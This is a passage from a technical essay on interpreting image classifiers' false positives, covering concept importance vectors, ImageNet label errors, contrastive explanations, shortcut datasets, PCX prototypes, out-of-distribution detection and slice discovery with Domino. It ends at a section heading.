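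Importance vectors have fewer entries than most data that people put through UMAP, and each entry belongs to a concept, so when two concepts matter most, the analyst can plot one contribution against the other. A lemon at (6, 1.5) got 6 from peel and 1.5 from the wedge, and a gap between two groups is a real difference in those contributions. Images that overlap on the plot may still differ in the concepts it leaves out. For a class like "lemon", though, a few such plots would cover most of the evidence.

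## Using the groups to explain false positives

Beside their map of lemons, Fel and colleagues show several pictures that the ResNet-50 wrongly classified as lemons, and use the strategies on the map to explain the errors. They attribute the misclassification of an orange to the peel texture it shares with lemons, and that of a cathedral roof to its wedge shape, which resembles a cut lemon.

Both explanations are plausible, and the one for the roof is informative too, since few people would look at a roof and think of lemons. But they are illustrations, not tests. Written out, the argument for the orange goes like this:

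1. The orange belongs to the peel group, because peel has the largest entry in its importance vector.
2. The network accepts the images in this group because of their peel texture.
3. Therefore, peel texture caused the network to misclassify the orange.

### What membership of a group leaves open

The first premise is a matter of calculation, but every image has a largest entry, even when its lead is narrow or the concepts fit the image badly. The concepts are more likely to be a bad fit for the roof than for the orange, because they came from the lemon class, which may have no concept closer to a roof than a wedge. Similarly, the shovel class had nothing closer to a spacesuit than ski pants. An analyst should therefore check how far the top concept leads the second and how much of the lemon score the concepts account for.

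The second premise depends on the name "peel texture" being accurate, but most patches of lemon peel are also yellowish, rounded and slightly shiny, and the network may respond to any of these properties. Smoothing the pits in the peel without changing its colour, then recomputing the concept coefficient, would help to separate the effect of texture from the effects of the other properties.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. Peel leads in 90 per cent of the images on the map, so about nine in ten mistakes would be in the peel group even if they had nothing to do with peel. The roof is a better case in this respect, because the wedge leads in less than 10 per cent of the images, so a mistake is less likely to be in its group by chance.

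Most photographs of oranges also show peel, and the network presumably classifies most of them correctly, so peel alone can't explain why it got this one wrong. Something must distinguish this photograph from the others, such as an unusually high peel coefficient or the absence of whatever normally identifies an orange.

### Whether the network was wrong at all

The argument also assumes that the classifier made a mistake. A false positive is an answer that disagrees with the label, and the label may be wrong or incomplete. If a picture of a lemon is labelled "orange", or a picture of a bowl containing both fruits is labelled only "orange", the answer "lemon" counts as a false positive even though there is a lemon in the picture.

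Such images are common in ImageNet. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing. They drew boxes around the ImageNet objects that a viewer notices immediately. About 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong, 33.3 per cent of the images needed more than one label, and 3.8 per cent showed nothing from any ImageNet class. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff.

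Faulty labels are even more common among a classifier's apparent mistakes. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used the new annotations to check a ResNet-50 that got a quarter of the validation images wrong. Of these images, 28 per cent had a wrong label, compared with 11.1 per cent of all images by Guo's count. Of the 1,892 images that 66 classifiers all got wrong, 61 per cent had a wrong label, and another 26 per cent had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. An analyst who seeks reliable examples by looking for false positives that many networks share will therefore collect many faulty labels.

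However, the network can still be wrong when the label is wrong. Volkov and colleagues found 2,763 images that show a single ImageNet class, but not the one on the label. Four classifiers trained on ImageNet labels gave the corrected class for only about 36 per cent of them. In most of the other cases both the label and the network were wrong, so there is still a mistake to explain. The corrected labels may also be wrong. Guo compared them with an earlier relabelling, and for 86 per cent of the images the two agreed on whether the original label was right.

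For stronger networks, the proportion of apparent mistakes that aren't clear mistakes can be even higher. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), five reviewers examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a very large network made on 20,000 validation images. The original labels already allowed several correct answers per image, but the reviewers still decided that in 298 cases (44 per cent) the prediction was correct, the case was unclear or the label was faulty.

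Of the 378 mistakes that remained, the panel classed 64 per cent as confusions between two similar classes, which would include mistaking an orange for a lemon. It attributed 13.8 per cent to spurious correlation. For example, the network labelled a desk with a monitor and a mouse but no computer as "desktop computer". The panel judged this from the pictures, without examining the network's calculations. Importance vectors could show whether the monitor and mouse raised the score for "desktop computer".

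Label faults can also distort the reliability of a whole strategy. A pile of round, yellow objects may well contain more than one kind of fruit. Suppose the concept's reliability of 40 per cent is precision, so that 60 of every 100 images in the group are false positives. If 10 of the 60 turned out to show a lemon after all, the precision would rise to 50 per cent. (How common this is on the published map is unknown. Volkov and colleagues make no claims about ImageNet's training images, which the map may include.)

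### Which strategy contains most of the errors

With the labels checked, the analyst can divide the remaining false positives among the strategies. If we calculate prevalence p_j and reliability r_j on the images predicted as the class, strategy j's share of the false positives is

share_j = p_j(1 − r_j) / Σ_i p_i(1 − r_i)

For 100 predicted lemons, the earlier example of a peel group that is right nine times out of ten gives these shares:

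| Strategy | Images | Reliability | False positives | Share of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peel | 90 | 90% | 9 | 60% |
| Pile | 10 | 40% | 6 | 40% |

Someone who wants to prevent as many false positives as possible should therefore start with peel, while someone deciding whether to trust a single prediction should worry more about a pile.

To explain an error, it helps to compare a group's share of the errors with its share of the images. In this example, the pile group has 10 per cent of the images but 40 per cent of the errors, four times its proportionate share. The peel group has 90 per cent of the images but 60 per cent of the errors, two-thirds of its proportionate share. An image in the peel group is therefore less likely than average to be a false positive, so knowing that the orange is in that group does little to explain why the network got it wrong.

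If the pile's published reliability is its precision, peel contains more of the false positives on the real map too, unless peel's precision is above about 93 per cent.

### Why "lemon" and not "orange"

A share of errors describes a group of images, so to explain a single image we have to return to the contrast between two classes. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) gives the example of a teapot whose spout may be enough to explain why it is a teapot and not a vase, without fully explaining why it is a teapot. The orange's peel, by contrast, may explain most of its lemon score but little of that score's lead over "orange".

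In the second-to-last layer, the choice between two classes depends on a single direction. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) isolates it by subtracting one class's weights from the other's. If we ignore the constants, "lemon" scores higher than "orange" exactly when a·(w_lemon − w_orange) is positive, where a is the layer's activation. Any part of the activation at right angles to this direction adds the same amount to both scores, so it can't affect which score is higher.

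To divide the lead of "lemon" over "orange" among the concepts, we replace the activation a with its reconstruction plus the remainder r:

y_lemon − y_orange = Σ_i u_i · [v_i·(w_lemon − w_orange)] + (b_lemon − b_orange) + r·(w_lemon − w_orange)

The terms in the sum are the contrastive importances of Visser and colleagues. Of the other two terms, one is the difference between the constants, and the other is the effect of what the concepts did not reconstruct.

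Suppose the orange from the earlier example, whose peel raised both scores almost equally, was photographed on its tree. Suppose also that the network has learned to treat leaves as slight evidence against "orange", perhaps because most of its training pictures of oranges were taken in kitchens.

| Source | Lemon score | Orange score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peel | 5.00 | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| Foliage | 0.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
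| Constant | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Not reconstructed | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.50 |
| Total | 5.10 | 4.55 | 0.55 |

A strategic cluster graph for lemons would show this picture in the colour for peel. But foliage contributes four times as much to the lead as peel does. Foliage has zero importance in the lemon vector, so no grouping based on that vector could reveal its role.

The remainder, which is the part that the concepts failed to reconstruct, adds only 0.10 to a lemon score of 5.10, but it reduces lemon's lead over orange by 0.50, almost as much as the lead itself. If it had reduced the lead by another 0.60, the network would have answered "orange" while the concepts still indicated "lemon". The remainder should therefore be small compared with the difference between the two scores, which is a much stricter condition when the scores are close.

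The choice of concepts affects how much ends up in the remainder. In their experiments, Visser and colleagues described images using the concepts of the target class (here "lemon"), but their definition also allows concepts from the competing class or from both. For the orange, it makes sense to use both, because lemon concepts may not capture what normally identifies an orange.

Visser and colleagues also average contrastive importance over a set of images, such as those the network confuses. An analyst could compute this average separately for the oranges that the network classified as lemons and for those it classified correctly. If peel has the same average in both sets, it doesn't explain the difference between them. Positive and negative values may cancel, so Visser and colleagues also average the absolute values.

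Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, give an example where explaining one class at a time failed. For each class, they extracted six concepts, found an image crop that strongly expressed each one, and stacked the six crops into a new picture. If the network relies on those concepts, it should assign the picture to that class. But a ResNet-50 gave the "Alaskan malamute" picture a probability of 0.14 for that class, 0.16 for "Siberian husky" and 0.37 for "Eskimo dog", because the concepts described sled dogs in general. When the researchers chose the concepts using a linear classifier trained to separate malamute activations from husky activations, the probability for "Alaskan malamute" rose to 0.50.

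The correct class's score may also help explain an error. For the indigo bunting that a ResNet-50 mistook for a goldfinch, *CE-FAM* lists the concepts with the largest effects on the "indigo bunting" score. This could reveal that a feature the network normally relies on was missing, which the goldfinch score alone would not show.

### Removing the concept

If peel caused the error, removing it should change the answer. In the example, removing peel reduces the lemon score to 0.10 and the orange score to −0.20, so lemon still scores higher than orange. Removing foliage leaves the lemon score at 5.10 and raises the orange score to 5.55, so the network correctly answers "orange". The test correctly identifies foliage as the concept that decided between the two fruits.

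If removing peel changes the prediction from "lemon" to "orange", that is much stronger evidence that peel kept the network from predicting "orange" than a change to some third class would be. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and with the scores for both fruits near zero, a third class would probably come first. The prediction for a real lemon would also change if it lost its main evidence, so a change to a third class shows only that the network needed peel to predict "lemon".

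In tests on beagles and English foxhounds, Visser and colleagues removed concepts step by step and found that the difference between the two scores moved in the direction the signs predicted. This supports using the signs to choose which concept to remove. But the difference can move without changing which class scores higher, so to explain a particular false positive we would still have to check whether removing the concept changes the prediction.

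Removing a direction from the activation also doesn't test whether the direction's name is right. Testing the name requires editing the image itself, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag on the horse photographs.

### The concept without the object

The opposite test is to find new images that contain the concept but not the object, and see whether the network classifies them as the object. For peel, images of unpeeled oranges would work, and the validation set already has 50 images in the "orange" class. If the network classifies very few of these as lemons, peel is not sufficient by itself, even if the strategic cluster graph suggests it is.

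Herdt and Otero Baguer built their test images from crops of pictures that the network had not assigned to the class. For "basketball", the crops came from pictures it had classified as a balloon, a racket, volleyballs, a wooden spoon and a rugby ball. The network classified the stack of six crops as a basketball. The test succeeded for 710 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with concepts from the last convolutional layer, but for only 300 with concepts from an earlier layer. With last-layer concepts, it succeeded for 941 classes when the crops could also come from pictures that the network had assigned to the class.

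This shows that the six concepts together are often sufficient, but not which of them matter. The researchers also used the network's predictions rather than the labels to decide which pictures to exclude, so some crops may show part of the real object in a picture the network misclassified.

Neuhaus and colleagues, who found the feeder shortcut for "hummingbird", created a dataset called Spurious ImageNet for a more realistic test with ordinary photographs. They started from a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to the pixels. For each class, they multiplied every entry of the second-to-last layer's activation by its weight for that class, then applied PCA to the resulting vectors. This splits the class score into a constant and one contribution per PCA component. They also generated an artificial picture for each component by starting from plain grey and adjusting the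 pixels to increase its contribution.

A component was a suspected shortcut if this picture and the training images that most strongly expressed the component showed something other than the object. One person reviewed ten components for each class, which took about 13 hours, and a second person checked the suspects. They agreed on 322 shortcuts in 233 classes. The contributions measure departures from the average training image of the class, so the method is suited to finding features such as a feeder, which only some of the hummingbird pictures contain, but would probably miss a feature that nearly all of them share.

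The dataset covers 100 of these shortcuts, with 75 photographs for each. The researchers ranked the nine million photographs in OpenImages, a separate collection, by the relevant component's contribution. They kept a highly ranked photograph if two people agreed that it showed the shortcut but not the object, and if at least two of four classifiers still predicted the class. The human check matters because, as Guo's results show, agreement among classifiers can also indicate a faulty label.

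Neuhaus and colleagues scored each network by comparing the probability it gave these photographs with the probability it gave real test images of the class. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen real image gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen one of these photographs. A network that never relied on the shortcut should score close to 1. The last column gives the score after the researchers removed the positive contributions of the known shortcuts.

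| Network | Training images | Mean AUC | Mean AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 | 0.925 |

For the robust ResNet-50, a photograph with only the shortcut got a higher probability than a real example 37 per cent of the time. This network was at a disadvantage because the photographs had been ranked using its own components. But the other networks also scored well below 1, so the shortcuts aren't peculiar to one network. Training first on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection, helped, possibly because it has separate classes for things like bird feeders and flags. Even then, shortcuts strongly affected some classes, including "flagpole" (the US flag) and "bookshop"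 (storefronts).

These figures show that the shortcuts can produce false positives, but they don't measure how often, because the researchers chose photographs that had already fooled at least two classifiers. In a stricter search, they took the 625 highest-ranked photographs that the robust network had assigned to a class, and kept those that didn't show the object but that three other classifiers also assigned to that class. This left 77 photographs for "hummingbird" and 179 for "freight car", where the shortcut is graffiti.

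Some of these errors would never appear on a strategic cluster graph. ImageNet has few pictures of feeders without hummingbirds, so a feeder strategy could be close to 100 per cent reliable there and still misclassify an empty feeder as a hummingbird elsewhere. Other shortcuts do cause errors on the ordinary test set, where low reliability can reveal them. For example, jets of water appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and the networks mistake many fountains for fireboats.

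The last column of the table combines the two tests by removing the concept from images that lack the object. For other networks, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for the direction in each network that varied most closely with the original component across the class's training images. Every AUC in the table rose. The robust ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57.4 to 56.8 per cent, partly because it had been using shortcuts to recognise objects that were outside the cropped image, such as a hockey puck. The other networks lost at most 0.1 percentage points. So the shortcuts caused part of the false acceptance, but much of it remained in the robust network, which had an AUC of 0.763 after the removal.

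## Typical strategies as prototypes, and false positives that fit none

Some false positives follow a pattern, while others are isolated mistakes. A network that relies on bird feeders to recognise hummingbirds will misclassify many pictures of feeders, whereas a cathedral roof that resembles a slice of lemon may be the only mistake of its kind. A strategic cluster graph can't distinguish the two cases, because it colours every image by its top concept, however unusual the evidence. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with *prototypical concept-based explanations* (PCX), which model a class's typical strategies as probability distributions so that an analyst can calculate how well a new prediction fits them.

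### Fitting a mixture to the relevances

PCX starts from the training images of one class. For each image, it runs layer-wise relevance propagation back to a hidden layer and adds up the relevance within each channel, treating each channel as one concept. PCX also works with extracted concepts, such as those from NMF, which are easier to interpret, but single channels account for the whole layer.

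The researchers then divide each image's relevances by the sum of their absolute values, which gives a list of shares, ν. (As with dividing importance vectors by their length, this hides how strong the evidence was.) To all the lists for the class, they fit a *Gaussian mixture*:

p(ν) = λ₁·N(ν; μ₁, C₁) + … + λ_m·N(ν; μ_m, C_m)

Each N is a multidimensional bell curve centred at μ_i. Its covariance matrix C_i describes how widely the relevances spread around the centre and which concepts vary together. The weight λ_i is roughly the component's share of the images, and the weights add up to 1.

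Fitting often starts from k-means centres. The procedure calculates the probability that each image belongs to each component, uses these probabilities to update the centres, covariances and weights, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. As *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains, k-means is the special case in which all components have equal weights and the same round shape, which shrinks until each point belongs entirely to its nearest centre. A mixture also allows stretched clusters and partial membership.

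Each component represents one decision strategy, and its centre is called its *prototype*. The centre is an average that may not match any real image, so Dreyer and colleagues illustrate it with the closest training images. Unlike a colour on a strategic cluster graph, a component can represent a combination of concepts.

### Overused and underused concepts

A new prediction belongs to the component under which its relevances have the highest density N(ν; μ_i, C_i). The logarithm of p(ν), called the log-likelihood, measures how typical the prediction is of the class as a whole. To see where the prediction departs from the prototype, we subtract one from the other:

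Δ_i(ν) = ν − μ_i

A positive entry means the network used a concept more than is typical for this strategy, and a negative entry means it used the concept less.

Suppose we fit two components to the class "lemon" and look at only two concepts, peel and wedge. The "whole fruit" prototype has 60 per cent of its relevance on peel and 10 per cent on wedge, with standard deviations of 10 and 5 points. The "slice" prototype has 20 per cent on peel and 50 per cent on wedge, with standard deviations of 10 points each. Nine in ten lemons belong to the first component, and within each component the two concepts vary independently. The network classifies three other pictures as lemons.

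| Picture | Relevance (peel, wedge) | Nearest prototype | Difference | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 65, 5 | whole fruit | +5, −5 | −6.5 |
| Roof | 25, 45 | slice | +5, −5 | −9.0 |
| Yellow car | 20, 5 | whole fruit | −40, −5 | −14.3 |

The orange and the roof are each close to a prototype, but the car is far from both prototypes. The difference vector shows that the peel concept has much less relevance for the car than it should for a whole fruit. Three quarters of the car's relevance lies on other concepts, which would show up as overused in the complete vector.

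The roof's log-likelihood is lower than the orange's mainly because few lemons belong to the slice component. A cut-off at −8 would flag the roof as atypical even though it fits the slice component well, so the fit to the nearest component is worth checking as well as the fit to the class.

The covariance can reveal an unusual combination of values that are ordinary by themselves. If peel and wedge have a correlation of −0.8, an image one standard deviation above average in both is much less typical than an image one standard deviation above average in peel and one below in wedge. Their squared distances from the centre, allowing for the covariance, are 10 and 1.1. The difference vector alone doesn't show this, so Dreyer and colleagues also describe how to break the distance into contributions from single concepts and from pairs.

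### Relevances against activations

An analyst could fit the same mixture to activations, which would be simpler. Dreyer and colleagues compared the two approaches on 20 ImageNet classes, using VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 and averaging over the layers. The table lists the results for the networks in that order, and higher values are better throughout.

| Measure | Relevances | Maximum activations |
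|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.4, 66.5, 71.3 | 27.5, 39.5, 36.1 |
| Outlier detection | 70.9, 78.8, 82.8 | 54.3, 57.7, 57.3 |
| Faithfulness | 12.2, 14.2, 7.4 | 11.9, 12.5, 6.3 |
| Sparseness | 37.1, 36.6, 37.0 | 7.1, 4.9, 9.8 |
| Stability | 91.7, 90.6, 96.1 | 99.3, 99.2, 99.1 |

*Coverage* is the percentage of held-out images that the method assigns to the correct one of eight known groups; guessing would give 12.5%. Relevances did far better than activations on coverage and on detecting outliers. The two hardly differed on faithfulness, which measures how much removing the nearest prototype's top concepts lowers the class score. Prototypes built from activations were more stable when refitted on different subsets of the images.

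The eight groups in the coverage test were eight classes from one animal family, such as cats or snakes, with one prototype per class. The test therefore shows that relevances separate similar classes well, but not that a mixture finds the true strategies *within* a class, which we need to explain false positives.

Relevances also have a built-in advantage in this test. To calculate them, we choose a class whose score to explain, and that class's weights affect the result. Two images with identical activations would get different relevances if we explained the lynx score for one and the leopard score for the other. Some of the improvement in coverage may come from this extra information about the class.

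The method used to calculate relevance also matters. Gradient times input did almost as well as the ε-rule on VGG and ResNet, but on EfficientNet its coverage was 50.8, compared with 71.3 for the ε-rule. An analyst who changes the network can't assume the same method will still be the best.

### Cartons, tigers and a blurred tie

For the ImageNet class "carton", the most characteristic concept of VGG-16's prototype was a grey watermark in Chinese characters. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) notes that earlier researchers had found this shortcut with SpRAy. Pixel heatmaps are well suited to finding it because the watermark is usually in the centre of the picture.

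The prototype alone doesn't show that the watermark causes false positives. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested this by adding a similar watermark to every image in ImageNet's validation set. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent, and the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by 7.56 percentage points, from almost nothing. It labelled one watermarked picture of a pencil sharpener "carton". The new watermark had different wording from those in the training images, so the network seems to respond to such lettering in general rather than to particular words. *Mark My Words* (2023) reports that the Chinese watermarks also affect many other ImageNet classes.

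None of the carton images in the original validation set has the watermark, so this strategy can't be found there. PCX finds it because Dreyer and colleagues fit the mixture to training images.

They also found a cluster of pictures of cats sitting in cartons. These pictures fitted the class badly when the mixture had only one component, yet the network gave them a high probability for "carton", partly because of their cat features. One might expect the network to also mistake some cats without cartons for cartons, but the researchers didn't test this.

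The class "tiger cat" is meant for domestic cats, but its training images include many tigers, probably because ImageNet's creators collected pictures by searching for class names. With eight components, one of a ResNet-18's prototypes consisted of tigers. If the network classified a correctly labelled photograph of a tiger as "tiger cat", that would be a false positive close to this prototype. The network would have learned the strategy from wrong labels, so correcting them would be the obvious first remedy.

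In the last case, VGG-16 classified a blurred picture from LSUN, a separate image collection, as a "Windsor tie". The picture was close to one of the tie prototypes because both had high relevance on a channel that responds to blur. Many training images for ties have a low resolution, and the network had learned to use blur as evidence of a tie.

### Habitual and unusual errors

The tie and the invented yellow car are different kinds of false positive. A false positive close to a prototype comes from a *habitual* strategy, because the network accepts many genuine members of the class on similar evidence. One far from every prototype comes from an *unusual* decision.

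A habitual error is likely to recur, and the training images near the prototype show what the strategy normally looks like, so they may also show what is wrong with it. Those images are a poor guide to an unusual error, for which the difference vector is more useful. In both cases, the distance does not prove which concept changed the answer, and proving that still requires the contrast with the competing class or an edit to the image.

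What counts as "habitual" also depends on the class. Dreyer and colleagues show a blurred image of an ambulance that VGG-16 classified correctly but that fitted its class badly, because the network relied on blur. The blur channel is ordinary evidence for a Windsor tie but unusual for an ambulance.

An obvious use of the log-likelihood is to flag any prediction for which it falls below a certain value. Dreyer and colleagues tested this on networks trained to recognise the 200 bird species in the CUB-200 dataset. They gave these networks pictures of scenes, textures and other things that weren't birds, and measured how well the log-likelihood separated them from pictures of birds. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, PCX averaged 98.0. The next best established method averaged 92.0, and Energy, which combines all the class scores into one number, averaged 87.4.

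Energy's low average comes mostly from EfficientNet, where it averaged 70.8. On VGG and ResNet it reached 95.4 and 96.0, only about three points below PCX. Energy did slightly better than PCX on CIFAR-10 (89.5 to 87.2) and ImageNet (99.6 to 99.1). PCX is therefore competitive as an alarm, but its main advantage is that the difference vector can explain the result.

All these results used a single Gaussian per class, so they don't show whether several prototypes would help. The pictures were also much easier to tell from birds than an orange is from a lemon. The outlier test in the earlier table is closer to ordinary false positives, because its outliers came from other classes of the same animal family. PCX scored between 70.9 and 82.8 on that test.

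### Why an alarm misses habitual errors

The alarm measures whether a decision is typical, so it misses errors that the network makes habitually. This is why the blurred LSUN picture passed as a normal Windsor tie. Lowering the tolerance wouldn't help much, because the alarm would also reject the many real ties that the network recognises by their blur.

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, measured how large this blind spot can be. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell waterbirds from landbirds on images that showed 70 per cent of the waterbirds against water and 70 per cent of the landbirds against land. They tested it on landscapes without birds and on unrelated pictures, such as house numbers. Their detector fitted a Gaussian to each class's activations, with a cut-off that accepted 95 per cent of normal bird pictures. It failed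 to flag 69.35 per cent of the empty landscapes but only 0.80 per cent of the unrelated pictures. The network classified 93.9 per cent of the empty water scenes as waterbirds, so these were the false positives that the shortcut produces.

In some cases, no alarm based on the network's activations can work. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. A detector based on distances between activations separated the dogs from the training classes with a score of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its activations for them overlapped. Relevances can't restore the missing information, because they depend only on a layer's activations, the later layers and the class we choose to explain. A dog and a cat with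 identical activations therefore get identical relevances for "cat".

More prototypes may reduce the problem when the activations do differ. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that the average of a class lies close to its majority, such as waterbirds on water, so an empty water scene may also lie close to that average. They classified the training images with an initial set of prototypes, gave each class separate prototypes for the images classified correctly and those misclassified, then reassigned each image to the nearest prototype. On several datasets with known shortcuts, this improved detection by an average of 4.7 per cent over the second-best method. They used activations, and nobody has shown that the same split would improve PCX.

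More directly, a person could inspect each prototype once and mark the suspicious ones. Dreyer and colleagues suggest this for "buckeye", the nut of the horse chestnut, where one prototype shows whole trees instead of the nut. The alarm would then flag new predictions that are close to a marked prototype, as well as those far from every prototype. With labelled images, the analyst could also calculate each prototype's precision, which might reveal a bad strategy that looks reasonable in pictures.

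The opposite problem is that many unusual decisions are correct. Besides the blurred ambulance, the published outliers include an ostrich behind a fence, a bald eagle exhibit hanging from a ceiling, and a tiger cat asleep on a jaguar-patterned blanket, all of which the network classified correctly.

Suppose a network makes 1,000 "lemon" predictions, of which 100 are wrong, and the alarm flags 5 per cent of the right ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. It flags 45 correct predictions and 20 false positives. A flagged prediction is about three times as likely as average to be wrong, but most flagged predictions are still right, and the alarm misses 80 of the 100 errors.

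### Cars and floods seen from drones

In March 2026, Heydari, Said and colleagues extended PCX beyond classification in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*. They studied drone pictures of a flood, using one network that marks the flooded areas (segmentation) and another that draws boxes around cars (detection). The procedure is almost the same, except that each list of relevances explains one marked area or one box instead of a whole image's class.

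Heydari and colleagues fitted four components for cars and got prototypes for white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurred cars. The groups may differ so much by colour because the relevances came from the detector's first block, and early layers respond mostly to simple properties. The blurred group contained 11 per cent of the training examples, and its average relevances pointed almost exactly the opposite way from those of cars overall (a cosine similarity of −0.98). They suggest warning users about any new detection in this group. For floods, they fitted ten components, including ones for long, narrow floods, wide flooded plains and small areas of street flooding.

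In one unusual false positive, the detector mistook a window in a roof for a white car, and PCX flagged the detection as an outlier. The difference vector showed that the detector had overused a concept for the side windows of white vehicles. This plausibly explains the error, and the box's label alone wouldn't have revealed it.

However, this is a single example, and Heydari and colleagues don't report what share of the detector's false positives PCX flags or how many correct detections it also flags. The detector scored only 0.571 for cars on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, so it should have made enough mistakes to measure both.

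### How many prototypes to use

Whether an error counts as habitual or unusual depends on the number of components. The cats in cartons were outliers when the class had one component, but they had their own prototype when it had eight. If the network mistook a cat for a carton, the error could therefore count as unusual with one component and habitual with eight, although the network is the same.

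When Dreyer and colleagues used more prototypes, coverage and outlier detection improved, but the prototypes became less stable. More prototypes can also reveal useful distinctions. A single prototype for "fireboat" showed boats spraying a little water, while multiple prototypes separated boats with jets of water from boats without them. That separation would help an analyst studying the fountains that networks mistake for fireboats.

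The researchers leave automatic selection to future work. BIC, a common criterion, rewards a mixture for fitting the data and penalises each additional parameter. *Turtle shell clustering* (2026) tested it on simulated data with 300 points from three Gaussians and 50 randomly scattered outliers. In all 248 reported runs, BIC chose four or five components because the outliers got clusters of their own. If the same happened with relevances, a few strange training images could get a prototype, and the alarm would then treat similar mistakes as typical.

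The covariances are another reason to keep the number of components small. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 512 channels, so each covariance matrix contains 131,328 separate values. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, or roughly 160 per component if there are eight. That is too few to invert the matrix, which is necessary to compute the density, unless the software adds a small constant to the variances. An image's log-likelihood may then depend heavily on that constant. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable when there are few images.

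Ignoring the covariances and measuring ordinary distances to the prototypes lowered the average on CUB-200 only from 98.0 to 97.1. In the coverage test, using ordinary distances to the mixture's own centres made almost no difference on VGG and lowered the result from 71.3 to 68.6 on EfficientNet. The loss in detecting outliers was larger when there were few prototypes.

Another option is to use fewer concepts. With 25 concepts from NMF, each covariance matrix would have only 325 distinct numbers, and people might find the difference vectors easier to read. But a false positive could then look typical because NMF left out whatever made it unusual.

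## Grouping errors by what the images show instead of how the model decided

A *slice* is a set of images that share something a person could name, such as oranges on trees. *Slice discovery* tries to find slices on which the model makes unusually many mistakes. It requires only the images, their labels and the model's predictions, whereas clustering heatmaps, importance vectors or relevances requires access to the network's layers.

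Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, state two requirements for a useful slice. It must be coherent, meaning that one understandable idea unites its images, and the model must do worse on it by some margin ε:

accuracy inside the slice < accuracy outside the slice − ε

Any set of misclassified images meets the second requirement, so the hard part is meeting both at once. Analysts normally search images that the model wasn't trained on. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out that a deep network usually fits its training images almost perfectly. Analysts can therefore learn little from its mistakes on those images about how it will do on new ones.

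### How Domino finds and names a slice

Domino, a method by Eyuboglu and colleagues, first converts each image into an *embedding*, a vector of numbers computed by a network separate from the classifier under study. For photographs, that network is CLIP, which gives an image and the text that describes it similar embeddings.

Domino then fits a Gaussian mixture, as PCX does, except that each component also has its own typical labels and predictions. If image i has the embedding z_i, the label y_i and the prediction ŷ_i, the fit maximises

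Σ_i log Σ_j λ_j · N(z_i; μ_j, C_j) · P_j(y_i)^γ · P_j(ŷ_i)^γ

Here λ_j is the weight of slice j, N is its bell curve, and P_j gives the probability of a label or a prediction within the slice. The setting γ determines how much the errors count. At γ = 0 the method clusters images by their embeddings alone, so an orange on a tree that the network classified correctly would share a slice with one it misclassified as a lemon. A higher γ separates the two. If γ is very high, the slices match the combinations of label and prediction, such as "labelled orange, predicted lemon", whatever the images show.

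Domino names a slice by averaging the embeddings of its images and subtracting the average embedding of the slice's most common class. It compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the closest phrase. For a slice of oranges on trees, subtracting the average embedding of oranges should leave something close to the embedding of "tree".

### The 1,235 test cases

Few datasets list the slices on which a model fails, so Eyuboglu and colleagues made their own test cases: 984 from photographs, 221 from chest X-rays and 30 from recordings of brain activity. Each consists of a dataset, a network trained on it and at least one known slice on which the network's accuracy is at least 10 points lower than on the rest of the dataset.

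The slices have three causes. In some cases, one kind of image made up only 1 to 10 per cent of its class. In others, the label was correlated with another feature, and the network failed on images where that correlation did not hold. In the rest, up to 30 per cent of the slice's labels were wrong.

The score, *precision-at-10*, is the share of a discovered slice's ten highest-ranked images that belong to the known slice. Domino identified 36 per cent of the known slices, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35 per cent of cases with rare images, 41 per cent of those with a correlated feature and 39 per cent of those with wrong labels.

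Eyuboglu and colleagues also replaced CLIP's embeddings with the classifier's own final-layer activations. On photographs, the average precision fell by nearly 15 points, but the gap was much smaller when a correlated feature caused the errors. They sensibly explain that a network relying on a feature will probably represent it in its activations. On the correlated-feature slices, simply sorting images by label and prediction did better than Domino's mixture. If a bird detector relies on sky, most of its false positives will be skies without birds, so sorting alone will group them. Domino's method therefore helped most with rare images and wrong labels, and least with correlated features.

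### Barlow and other methods in between

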